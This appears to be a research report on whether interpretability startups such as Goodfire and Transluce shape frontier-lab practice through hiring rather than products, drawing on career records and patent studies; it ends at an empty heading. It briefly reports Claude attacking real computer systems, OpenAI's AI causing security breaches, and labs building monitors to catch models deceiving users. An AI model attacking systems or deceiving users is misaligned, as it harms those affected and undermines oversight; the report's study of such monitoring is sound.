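# Staff movement between interpretability startups and frontier AI labs as a channel of influence

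## What are interpretability startups, and how could they influence a frontier lab?

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces the outputs it does. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have their own interpretability researchers, as do some universities, nonprofits and startups. Outside the labs, examples include Goodfire, a company, and Transluce, a nonprofit, both founded in 2024 and working in San Francisco. Researchers move between all these organizations, and by one account this is how the outside ones influence the labs.

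### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simulated neurons joined by connections whose strengths are set by training. Anyone who has the network on a computer can read every neuron's value while the model answers a question, but making sense of those values is hard. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a researcher can look at billions of neural signals within minutes, whereas a neuroscientist may need five years for a handful of neurons. Bau summarized much of the field as two questions: what information the network's internal activity holds, and which of that information the network uses.

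An early user of Monitor, an inspection tool that Transluce released in 2024, used it to diagnose and correct a mistake by Llama, Meta's downloadable model. When asked how many r's there are in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed that the question had activated clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed those neurons, and Llama gave the right answer, two. This is one person's anecdote about one word, and suppressing neurons may well spoil other answers, but Monitor revealed an apparent cause that would have been hard to guess from the wrong answer alone.

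Most neurons are harder to label than that, because a network packs many concepts into few neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a toy version: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, 2 and 3 bread. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero. From f it then rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂. In a common form, training minimizes

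‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes having many entries active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the entries of f features, and people can often put a name to one by looking at the texts that activate it. The October 2023 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* used this method to pull a large number of interpretable features out of a one-layer language model.

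Hopes were high for about a year. Then, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious text, and sometimes to unrelated text. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model. On practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well as the maps or better.

### Goodfire and Transluce

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire reported raising $50 million less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic joined it. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, in a round led by B Capital that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

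Goodfire sells a platform for finding out what a model has learned, changing its behavior in training and monitoring it in use. The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a demonstration in which its researchers halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. Its named partners are Microsoft and three organizations in biology or medicine: the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute (which built the DNA model Evo 2) and Prima Mente, whose model of epigenetic data Goodfire analyzed to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Buyers like these have models they want to understand and, presumably, few interpretability researchers of their own. Goodfire has many, and says its staff includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with professors on leave.

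OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes several conversations between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to explain security breaches that its AI had caused. No sale followed. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that reporting, says Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. In November, OpenAI instead agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, Transluce and two other organizations work on its internal models.

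Transluce is a small US 501(c)(3) charity, with 20 employees listed in Built In's *Transluce* entry. Its founders are Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, who came from MIT. They set out to build open tools for understanding AI systems, let the public vet the tools, and then work with labs and governments so that internal assessments meet the same standard. Interpretability is only part of Transluce's work. Of the 29 items on its *Research* page, ten are evaluations of model behavior, five are investigations of AI agents on the public internet, and eleven are about training AI models to examine other models. Most of the interpretability work is in this last group. Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, sets standards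 for meaningful oversight.

The two organizations have very different sources of funding. In a fundraising appeal from around the end of 2025, Transluce sought $11 million for the year and put earned revenue at about a fifth of its funding. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from AI developers as organizations. So Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Transluce lists among the users of its Docent software, were not paying customers that year. As of November 2026, Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations either.

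### The labs' own teams

Anthropic's interpretability team spent most of its history on a long-term program to break neural networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact to produce behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year toward work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team made this shift partly because newer Claude models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. The team therefore works on monitors that read the model's internal activity. It also investigates incidents, including recent ones in which Claude attacked real computer systems, to establish what was happening inside the model when it acted.

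Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn a year earlier, in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, calls the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team would no longer make ambitious reverse-engineering its main aim. It would instead work on problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, choose among them by its comparative advantage, and measure progress empirically.

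OpenAI's interpretability work is also older than either outside organization. In 2023 its researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions of individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and in 2024 they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Goodfire's researchers will now supplement OpenAI's staff by analyzing its models during training runs, a kind of forensic work that Anthropic does in-house. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

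### What would count as influence

Lab practice means how a frontier lab trains, tests, monitors and releases models, not what it publishes or praises. An outside organization has influence when it causes a change in lab practice that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Causing a change to happen earlier matters because labs release new models every few months, so a monitoring method adopted half a year early can cover several more models.

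Much of what gets called influence doesn't meet this definition. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who was once at OpenAI. That interest doesn't change how OpenAI trains a model until somebody acts on it. A citation is even weaker evidence of influence, since a lab's paper can cite a method that none of the lab's engineers ever run.

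A lab's investment in an interpretability startup is weak evidence that the startup influences how the lab builds its models. According to IT之家's summary, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, 2% of the $50 million round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Goodfire's announcement that the investment reflected a belief in mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers neural networks. Anthropic could hold that belief and invest in it without changing how it builds Claude. Donations from Anthropic employees to Transluce are even weaker evidence, because they are the choices of individuals.

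A startup comes closer to influencing a lab when the lab uses its tools. Transluce reports that its Docent software played a part in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before the model's release. Safety analysis is clearly part of a lab's practice, but whether Docent influenced it depends on what Anthropic's staff would have done without the software. They might have written something similar that same month, in which case Transluce saved them some work. But if they would have skipped that part of the analysis, Docent changed what the lab knew about the model before releasing it.

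Timing alone cannot show whether a startup influenced a lab. Google DeepMind's team and then Anthropic's moved toward practical, near-term work within about a year of each other, and a startup that had been urging this shift could claim both as successes. But the reasons Lindsey gives for Anthropic's move came largely from inside the lab: its own models were misbehaving, and their written reasoning was becoming less informative. Better evidence would be a lab document that credits the outside method and identifies what it replaced, or an account from the people who made the decision.

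### Six routes into a lab

An outside organization could change lab practice in at least six ways.

| Route | What reaches the lab | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method or finding in written form | Papers and citations |
| Free tools | Working software, often with its code | Downloads, mentions in a model's safety documents |
| Paid products | Software with support and customization | Customer lists, announced contracts |
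| On-site work | Outside researchers with access to internal models for a set time | Agreements and any reports that follow |
| Personal contact | Advice, early results, opinions about what is worth trying | Very little |
| Hiring | A researcher, with skills, habits and acquaintances | Job changes and author lists |

The differences in the last column make the routes hard to compare. A contract comes with a press release and a job change shows up on a profile page, but a dinner conversation that saves a lab three months on a bad idea leaves no record. Counting visible traces will therefore understate the influence of personal contact. It may also overstate the influence of hiring, since a job change is visible whether or not anything in the lab changed afterwards.

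The routes can also combine. A lab may hire a researcher because its staff admired her paper, and she may then install a free tool she wrote in her old job. Assigning credit then means asking which step, if removed, would have stopped or delayed the change. Her arrival added little if the lab's engineers were already using the tool, but it was decisive if the tool had been public for a year and nobody there could get it to work. With OpenAI's proposed purchase of Goodfire, these effects would have been almost impossible to separate, because the technology and the staff would have arrived together.

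### The claim, and why labs are a hard case

This report tests the claim that outside interpretability groups shape lab practice more through people who join the labs than through products. The claim would be supported if a lab changed its practice after a researcher arrived, having not used the same idea when it was only available in writing. Changes that came from software, papers or visiting researchers, without anyone changing jobs, would count against it. The claim could also be wrong because outside groups have little influence by any route, or because influence runs mostly from labs to startups. The latter is plausible, since an investor quoted in Goodfire's announcement advertised the company's team as "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind".

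Frontier labs are among the least promising customers for an interpretability startup. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model but has no one who can study its internals needs what Goodfire sells. Anthropic, by contrast, has a team that has published on interpretability for years, full access to Claude at every stage of training, and good reasons not to share that access. When an outside organization publishes a method, the lab's researchers can rebuild it for their own systems. Outside researchers have usually had to develop their methods on models that anyone can download, without knowing whether those methods would work on a lab's private models.

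This makes the labs a good test in one respect. If an outside supplier has changed practice at a lab with its own experts, the supplier probably had something those experts lacked. But using labs as the test also biases the comparison. A lab that can rebuild anything written down needs papers and products less than it needs what its staff can't learn by reading. Staff movement could appear more influential than papers or products at Anthropic or OpenAI for that reason alone, and the result would be weak evidence about the Mayo Clinic.

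A lab's own team, however large, cannot assess the lab independently. ITPro reports that OpenAI tied its November agreements to its commitments under a White House accord to accept independent assessment of its safety controls. Outside researchers can meet this need only while they work outside the lab, so a lab that hires them gains their skills but loses them as independent assessors.

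## Who has moved between these organizations, and in which direction?

All documented moves involving Goodfire or Transluce are arrivals. The researchers who joined include three from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two academics, and a co-founder of another outside organization. A search of personal pages, employer profiles, author lists and news coverage up to early December 2026 found nobody who had left either organization for a job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

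The lack of documented moves from interpretability startups to frontier labs is a problem for the claim that outside groups shape lab practice mainly through people who join the labs. The closest documented cases are two researchers who had worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and later took jobs at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The table gives one move per person.

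| Person | From | To | When | Specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind | Goodfire (co-founder) | 2024 | Interpretability of language models and game-playing AI |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI, at some earlier time | Goodfire | Between August 2024 and May 2025 | Interpretability |
| Neil Chowdhury | OpenAI | Transluce (founding team) | About 2024 | Safety, model evaluation |
| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley, where he is still a professor | Transluce (co-founder) | 2024 | Safety, model evaluation |
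| Sarah Schwettmann | MIT | Transluce (co-founder) | 2024 | Interpretability |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Probably by June 2025 | Interpretability methods |
| Stefan Heimersheim | FAR.AI, and Apollo Research before that | Google DeepMind | 2026 | Interpretability, deception detection |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI | By 2026 | Monitoring models' written reasoning |
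| Neel Nanda | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | By 2025 | Interpretability |
| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Announced June 2026 | Alignment, earlier interpretability |
| Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Anthropic | By 2026 | Interpretability |

### Arrivals at Goodfire

Tom McGrath worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, according to *Thomas McGrath*, his first-person profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He studied the internals of language models and of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, and worked on training data. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) credits him with founding DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, calls him a co-founder of the team and says he left Google in March 2024, a few months later than the date in his own profile. He may have stopped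 working before his employment formally ended.

McGrath then went to South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on. According to Contrary Research, he met Eric Ho and Dan Balsam after writing a document that closely matched their views, and the three founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had spent years building RippleMatch, a recruiting company. McGrath had already left DeepMind and wanted to start a company that would make interpretability useful, so Goodfire didn't hire him away from the lab.

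Nick Cammarata joined Goodfire after he had left OpenAI, possibly long after. Deng's announcement of August 2024 describes him as "formerly at OpenAI" and quotes him praising Goodfire's team, but doesn't list him as a member. By May 27, 2025 he was the first-named author of a Goodfire post on image-generating models, and he was still at the company in November 2026, according to The Information. What he knew about OpenAI's private models may have been out of date by the time he joined, though his general skill at interpretability wouldn't have been.

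Lee Sharkey came to Goodfire from two other organizations outside the frontier labs. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, a safety startup, and then co-founded Apollo Research, where he was chief strategy officer. He now leads a Goodfire team that develops parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. Goodfire published work on that method on June 28, 2025, so he had probably arrived by then. Two of his Apollo colleagues, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, may have moved with him. If they did, Goodfire drew more researchers from Apollo than from any frontier lab.

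Goodfire's descriptions of itself suggest that it has more lab alumni than those named here. Besides founding members of the labs' interpretability efforts, it mentions engineers who have worked at OpenAI, Google and Palantir, a data-analysis company. McGrath and Cammarata may be the only founding members it means. The engineers are presumably other people, but Goodfire doesn't name or count them. At its February 2026 funding round, Goodfire also mentioned staff who had left startups and nonprofits they founded, or put academic careers on hold.

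Some of Goodfire's most visible people have no lab background. Mark Bissell, a member of the technical staff, came from Palantir, and Myra Deng, the head of product, came from the investment firm Two Sigma, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Including Ho and Balsam, four of the seven Goodfire people named here came from neither a frontier lab nor interpretability research. An investor's description of the team as drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind fits two of the seven.

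### Arrivals at Transluce

Transluce's two founders came from universities, and at least one of them still holds a university post. Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce and is also a professor at Berkeley, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography published by another safety nonprofit, lists a PhD at Stanford followed by a postdoctoral post at OpenAI. He went from OpenAI to Berkeley, where he built up the research group he still runs, before co-founding Transluce.

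Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, earned her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and became a research scientist at its computer science laboratory. On her MATS page, *Sarah Schwettmann*, she still describes the MIT job in the present tense, under a heading that gives her post at Transluce. She may hold both jobs, or the page may be out of date.

Of the three people known to have joined Transluce's early team, only Neil Chowdhury counts as having moved from a lab. He worked on safety at OpenAI and then joined Transluce's founding team, according to MATS's profile *Neil Chowdhury*. The profile doesn't describe his OpenAI work as interpretability, so he may have brought knowledge of how a lab tests its models. That would be at least as useful to Transluce as interpretability experience, because Transluce does so much evaluation.

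### From outside organizations into the labs

Stefan Heimersheim is the best example of the movement the claim depends on, from smaller research organizations to frontier labs. After a PhD in astronomy at Cambridge, he did interpretability research at Apollo, where he worked on basic methods, including parameter decomposition, and on using a model's internal activity to detect deception. He then worked at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, until February 2026. FAR.AI's profile of him now lists Google DeepMind as his employer.

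His move shows that a frontier lab will hire an interpretability researcher who built his reputation outside such labs, but it doesn't show whether he changed anything at Google DeepMind. The profile lists him there as a member of technical staff but doesn't give his team or start date. By December 2026, he had been gone from FAR.AI for less than ten months.

Mikita Balesni also went from Apollo to a lab, OpenAI, but he is better known for work on monitoring the reasoning that models write down than for interpretability. By late 2026, OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three said they believed the real reason was their advocacy for safety.

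Apollo's old author list gives a rough idea of how common such moves are. The AI Alignment Forum's index page for the organization, *Apollo Research (org)*, lists 11 authors on Apollo's one-year update. At least three later moved to organizations covered here: Sharkey to Goodfire, Heimersheim to Google DeepMind by way of FAR.AI, and Balesni to OpenAI. At least two of the 11 therefore joined a frontier lab within a few years. The sample is tiny and Apollo may be unusual, but following everyone on an old list is fairer than collecting well-known names because it includes people who didn't move.

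Nobody seems to have published a similar exercise for Goodfire, though it would be easy enough to start. Three of the company's posts from February to May 2025 name a dozen authors, and their later papers would normally list any new employer.

### Universities, training programs and other labs

The labs also get interpretability researchers from other sources, such as academic science, and these compete with outside organizations as a channel of influence. Dan Mossing, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, writes in his MATS profile that he was a neuroscientist "in a previous life". Before joining Anthropic, he worked on interpretability at OpenAI, where he was one of the researchers who used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons in 2023.

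Training programs are another route into the labs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal bulletin from its interpretability team, includes a project on sparse autoencoders by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, listed under the Anthropic Fellows Program. A fellowship lets a lab work with people before deciding whether to hire them. Fellows also learn the lab's approach to interpretability first, which leaves less room for an outside organization's approach. The bulletin doesn't show how many fellows get permanent jobs.

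Other interpretability researchers besides Mossing have switched labs. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*. Arthur Conmy announced in June 2026 that he was moving in the opposite direction, leaving Google for Anthropic to work on AI safety, according to Outlook Business's *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. By then he was no longer mainly an interpretability researcher. On his website, he describes his work at Google DeepMind as training Gemini to be better aligned, and his interpretability research as past work.

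A founder of Google DeepMind's interpretability team left and went on to start Goodfire, and the team's current leader came from Anthropic. If people do carry methods and opinions with them, that leader may well be the team's most influential hire.

### How the count changes with the rules

Counting each person once, by the move in the table, gives these totals.

| Direction | Moves |
|---|---|
| Frontier lab to Goodfire or Transluce | 3 |
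| University to Goodfire or Transluce | 2 |
| Another outside organization to Goodfire or Transluce | 1 |
| Goodfire or Transluce to frontier lab | 0 |
| Another outside organization to frontier lab | 2 |
| Frontier lab to frontier lab | 3 |

The count is thus three moves from the labs to the two organizations and none in the other direction. It excludes the two moves from Apollo and FAR.AI to labs, which came from a different search. A fair total for all outside organizations would also have to include everyone who left a lab for Apollo, FAR.AI and the rest, and the table doesn't cover them.

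Excluding founders changes the count somewhat. Without McGrath the balance is 2 to 0, and no university moves remain, since Steinhardt and Schwettmann are both founders. A founder who learned the craft at a lab brings that skill to the new organization just as an employee does, and has more say over how the organization uses it. That is a reason to count founders, although one could exclude them because no employer chose them for what they knew.

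A stricter rule that counted only people who went straight from a lab to one of the two organizations would exclude McGrath, who spent time at South Park Commons in between, and Cammarata, who had already left OpenAI. Only Chowdhury might qualify, though his profile doesn't rule out a gap. A looser rule that counted anyone who had ever held a research post at a lab would add Steinhardt and make the balance 4 to 0.

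None of these choices changes the count of zero, but including interns and fellows might. Goodfire has run a fellowship in which each participant works with one of its senior researchers for three months and produces something tangible, such as a paper or a piece of infrastructure, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki. If a doctoral student completed the fellowship, returned to her university and joined Anthropic a year later, a count of staff moves would record her as going from a university to a lab, even though she had partly trained at Goodfire. There is no documented case of this, but it's probably the easiest way for a real flow of people to go unnoticed. Training programs such as MATS, which lists researchers from both Goodfire and Anthropic, could hide the same thing.

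Including advisers would change less. Cammarata was already a public supporter of Goodfire in August 2024, so counting that tie would date his move up to nine months earlier but leave its direction the same. Including outside assessors could reverse the overall balance. ITPro reports that Goodfire researchers will work at OpenAI under the November 2026 agreement, and counting four of them would change the tally from 3–0 to 3–4. But they remain Goodfire's employees, and OpenAI can end the arrangement without firing anyone, so they don't belong in a count of job changes.

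### What public career records miss

Moves from labs to startups are better documented publicly than moves in the opposite direction. A startup has good reason to tell investors and customers that its chief scientist ran a team at DeepMind, but no reason to announce that an engineer has left. The lab that hires the engineer probably won't announce it either, unless she is famous. Contrary Research names poaching by large technology companies as a risk for Goodfire, but it cites a general trend rather than a particular departure. If anyone did leave, the most likely trace would be an update to their personal page.

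Those pages are often out of date. A version of Conmy's website updated on June 2, 2026 still listed him at Google DeepMind, though he announced his move that month. News reports, by contrast, can describe moves before they happen. Outlook Business reported that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, would probably not start until 2027. A table that mixes announcement, departure and start dates can easily be wrong by a year.

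The table also overrepresents senior people. Of the six researchers in it who joined Goodfire or Transluce, four had founded either the organization they joined or the one they came from. A junior engineer who takes a monitoring tool from a startup to a lab and gets it working there might affect lab practice more than a well-known scientist, but would be much harder to find.

Even among famous researchers, moves are few in absolute terms. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, an automatically generated census, lists 27 publicly reported moves by researchers between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, including 12 from OpenAI to Meta in 2025. That is about 16 a year in a part of the industry that reporters watch closely, though Keenable warns that the list is incomplete and may contain errors.

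The labs are also vastly larger than the startups, which makes raw counts misleading. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed with Balesni, guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who signed an open letter on the pace of AI development were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If one in 5,000 of them left for Goodfire or Transluce each year, the two startups would gain about three people annually. Transluce has about 20 employees, so sending three people back would mean losing 15% of its staff. The venture firm SignalFire found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, Outlook Business reported. Unless that figure adjusts for the size of the two companies, part of it may reflect the difference in their headcounts.

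How surprising, then, is the absence of any known departure to a lab? Let p be the chance that an employee leaves for a frontier lab in a given year, v the chance that such a move leaves a public trace that a search would find, and N the number of person-years worked. If people decide independently, the probability of finding no departures is

(1 − pv)ᴺ

For Transluce, 20 people over two years gives N = 40 person-years, which is an overestimate because the team was smaller at the start. Suppose 5% of staff leave for a lab each year and half of those moves are findable. The probability of finding none is then 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. If 20% left each year, it would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Including Goodfire's staff would add person-years and make the lack of known moves stronger evidence, but the company gives no headcount in its description of the team. On these assumptions, a mass departure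 from Transluce to the labs would almost certainly have been found by now, but one or two people could easily have left without outsiders noticing.

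## What can a new hire bring that a paper or a tool cannot?

A frontier lab can get an outside researcher's papers and open-source code without hiring her. If she joins the lab, she can add tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn mostly by working with someone who has it. Patent studies in other industries suggest that a firm uses an inventor's ideas much more after hiring her, but that nearly half of the increase comes from the inventor reusing them in her own work.

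### What the hire knows

Suppose a new hire joins a team that is building monitors to catch a model deceiving its users. The team has ten ideas and time to try three. Papers won't help much with the choice, because they seldom describe the experiments that researchers decided against. She may have tried some of the ten at her old job and dropped them without publishing, since failed experiments seldom make good papers. If she is free to talk about them, a short conversation could save her new colleagues weeks.

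Experience also helps when something goes wrong, and many things can go wrong in training a sparse autoencoder. The loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, takes about one line of code, but a value of λ that worked in one paper may fail on a model whose internal activity x has a different scale. If every number in x doubles, and f and x̂ double with it, the first term quadruples while the second only doubles, so the engineer has to double λ to keep the same balance.

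Training can also lower the penalty in the formula without making f any sparser. The autoencoder builds x̂ by adding up a set of directions, each multiplied by one entry of f, so halving every entry and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty and leaves x̂ unchanged. Engineers prevent this by fixing the lengths of the directions. They may then find that many entries of f never activate on any text, or that the error from the first token of each text, where some language models have enormous internal activity, far exceeds the error from everything else.

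Researchers have published remedies for all these problems, but the symptoms look alike. The reconstruction is poor, or nobody can label the features. Someone who has trained fifty autoencoders may guess the cause from a graph of the training run, while a beginner tries the remedies one at a time. She will also have habits too routine to put in a paper, such as testing new code on a tiny model first, or reading texts that activate a feature only weakly before trusting its label. Her colleagues can learn these habits by working in the same code.

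A lab can ignore a paper, but a new hire brings some authority as well as knowledge. She can ask for computing time and access to a private model, and if the lab puts her in charge of a team, she can assign other people to her idea.

### The laser that people had to see

The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge in science comes from attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in early 1970, and other laboratories tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how. He found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

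Decades later, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained one of the missing details. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor up near the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram put it on the bench, the natural place for it, which made the lead too long.

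Written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. An American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins thought better cooperation here could have saved about six months and £2,000.

These findings are better evidence for the value of personal contact than for the value of hiring. Of the 12 transfers between laboratories that Collins mapped, only four involved someone moving for a long period, on a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a spell of work at the source laboratory. In the other eight, visits and phone calls were enough. A lab could presumably get much of an outside organization's tacit knowledge the same way, without recruiting anybody.

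Hiring has an advantage over visits when laboratories compete. Some of the scientists Collins studied answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so the visitor learned only what he knew to ask about. An employee has much less reason to hold back from her own team. But she needs to have done the work herself. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars of the laser but had never built one. By the same logic, a manager from an interpretability startup would bring a lab much less practical knowledge than one of the startup's engineers would.

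*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case outside laser research. Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western scientists managed to repeat the measurement only in 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Following ideas through patents

Collins could follow a dozen transfers by interviewing people, but researchers use patents to follow thousands. A US patent names its inventors, its owner and the earlier patents it builds on. If an inventor appears on one firm's patent and later on another's, she has probably changed jobs. If her new employer then cites her old patents more often, it is probably making more use of her ideas.

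Each step can go wrong. Applicants add some citations to avoid lawsuits, and patent examiners add others that the inventors may never have seen. An inventor who stops patenting after a move disappears from the data, even if she teaches her colleagues what she knows. An idea that improves a firm's testing but never leads to a patent leaves no citation, which is a serious gap for any study of lab practice.

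Hiring also looks more useful than it is because firms don't hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work was one factor in whether they moved. Good inventors get more citations wherever they work, and a firm tends to hire people whose subject it already cares about.

Almeida and Kogut's 1999 study of semiconductor engineers found that knowledge stayed more local in regions where engineers often moved between nearby firms, according to the summary in Singh and Agrawal (2010), *Recruiting for Ideas*. Engineers carrying ideas from job to job could explain this, but other explanations are hard to rule out. Regions with a lot of job-hopping may also have more professional associations and more bars where engineers meet and exchange ideas.

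Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used the patents of engineers who had moved from US firms to foreign ones to study when a firm gains knowledge from a new employee's earlier work elsewhere. Knowledge was more likely to move with the engineer if the new employer relied less on its own past technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already had, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas.

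### How far a recruit's ideas spread

Singh and Agrawal dealt with much of the selection problem by comparing citations before and after the move. They took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later changed firms, and matched each one with a patent from the same technology class and year whose inventor stayed. Then they counted how often the mover's new employer cited the patents in each group.

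| Citations per patent per year by the new employer | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Movers' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The movers' patents gained 0.0256 citations a year and the comparison patents gained 0.0010, so the simplest estimate of the effect is the difference, 0.0246. With further adjustments, Singh and Agrawal got 0.0283, an increase of 202% on the starting rate of 0.0140. In the version they published in 2011, the increase is 219%. If they had compared the two groups only after the move, as earlier studies did, they would have found a gap of 484%, partly because the new employers already cited the movers' patents unusually often before hiring them.

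The 200% increase is from a very low starting rate, so an inventor with ten such patents would bring her new employer about one extra citation every three and a half years.

Singh and Agrawal found a similar total increase when they compared more closely matched pairs of patents, and they then divided it by who made the citations. The recruit's own later patents accounted for about 46% of the increase, her co-inventors for 22%, and everyone else in the firm for the remaining 32%. The ideas did not spread much over time either. For at least eight years, the recruit made more than a third of the firm's citations to her own earlier work.

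These shares probably understate what colleagues learned. If the recruit and four new colleagues shared a patent that cited her old one, the study counted the citation as her own reuse, although the colleagues presumably now understood the idea too. The estimates also can't rule out that a firm hired her as part of a decision to enter a new field and might have taken up her ideas anyway. Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it.

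### What flows back to the old employer

A departure can also benefit the employer who loses the person, which researchers call reverse transfer. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) estimated that about 50% more knowledge flowed from inventors back to a place they had left than if they had never lived there. They attribute this to lasting social relationships, many of them through institutions. Their estimate is for places, though, so former employers may not have received much of the benefit.

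*Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) used about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor companies to show that after an inventor left one company for another, the old company became more likely to cite the new one's patents. Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest this happens because former colleagues stay in touch and because people at the old firm start to pay attention to work at the new one. They expect the second effect to be stronger when the new employer is a little-known startup, because a respected colleague's decision to go there makes its work seem worth following.

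Corredoira and Rosenkopf found reverse transfer mainly between firms in different regions, and suggest that neighboring firms already have many other ways to learn about each other's work. In their preliminary draft, *Learning from Those Who Left* (2006), citations increased by 21.9% when the inventor moved to another region, with no detectable effect when the move was within the same region. The figures in the published paper may differ.

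That draft also roughly compares hiring with business agreements. Before Corredoira and Rosenkopf controlled for firms' locations, hiring an inventor from another firm was associated with 11.5% more citations to that firm, and an alliance with it was associated with 13.4% more. After they controlled for location, the alliance effect remained, at 15.0%, but the hiring effect was no longer statistically significant. They think the hiring figure had reflected other kinds of contact between nearby firms. An alliance is different from buying a startup's software, and the draft is preliminary, but these results don't support the idea that hiring is a better way to learn from another firm than a formal agreement.

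### When hiring should matter most

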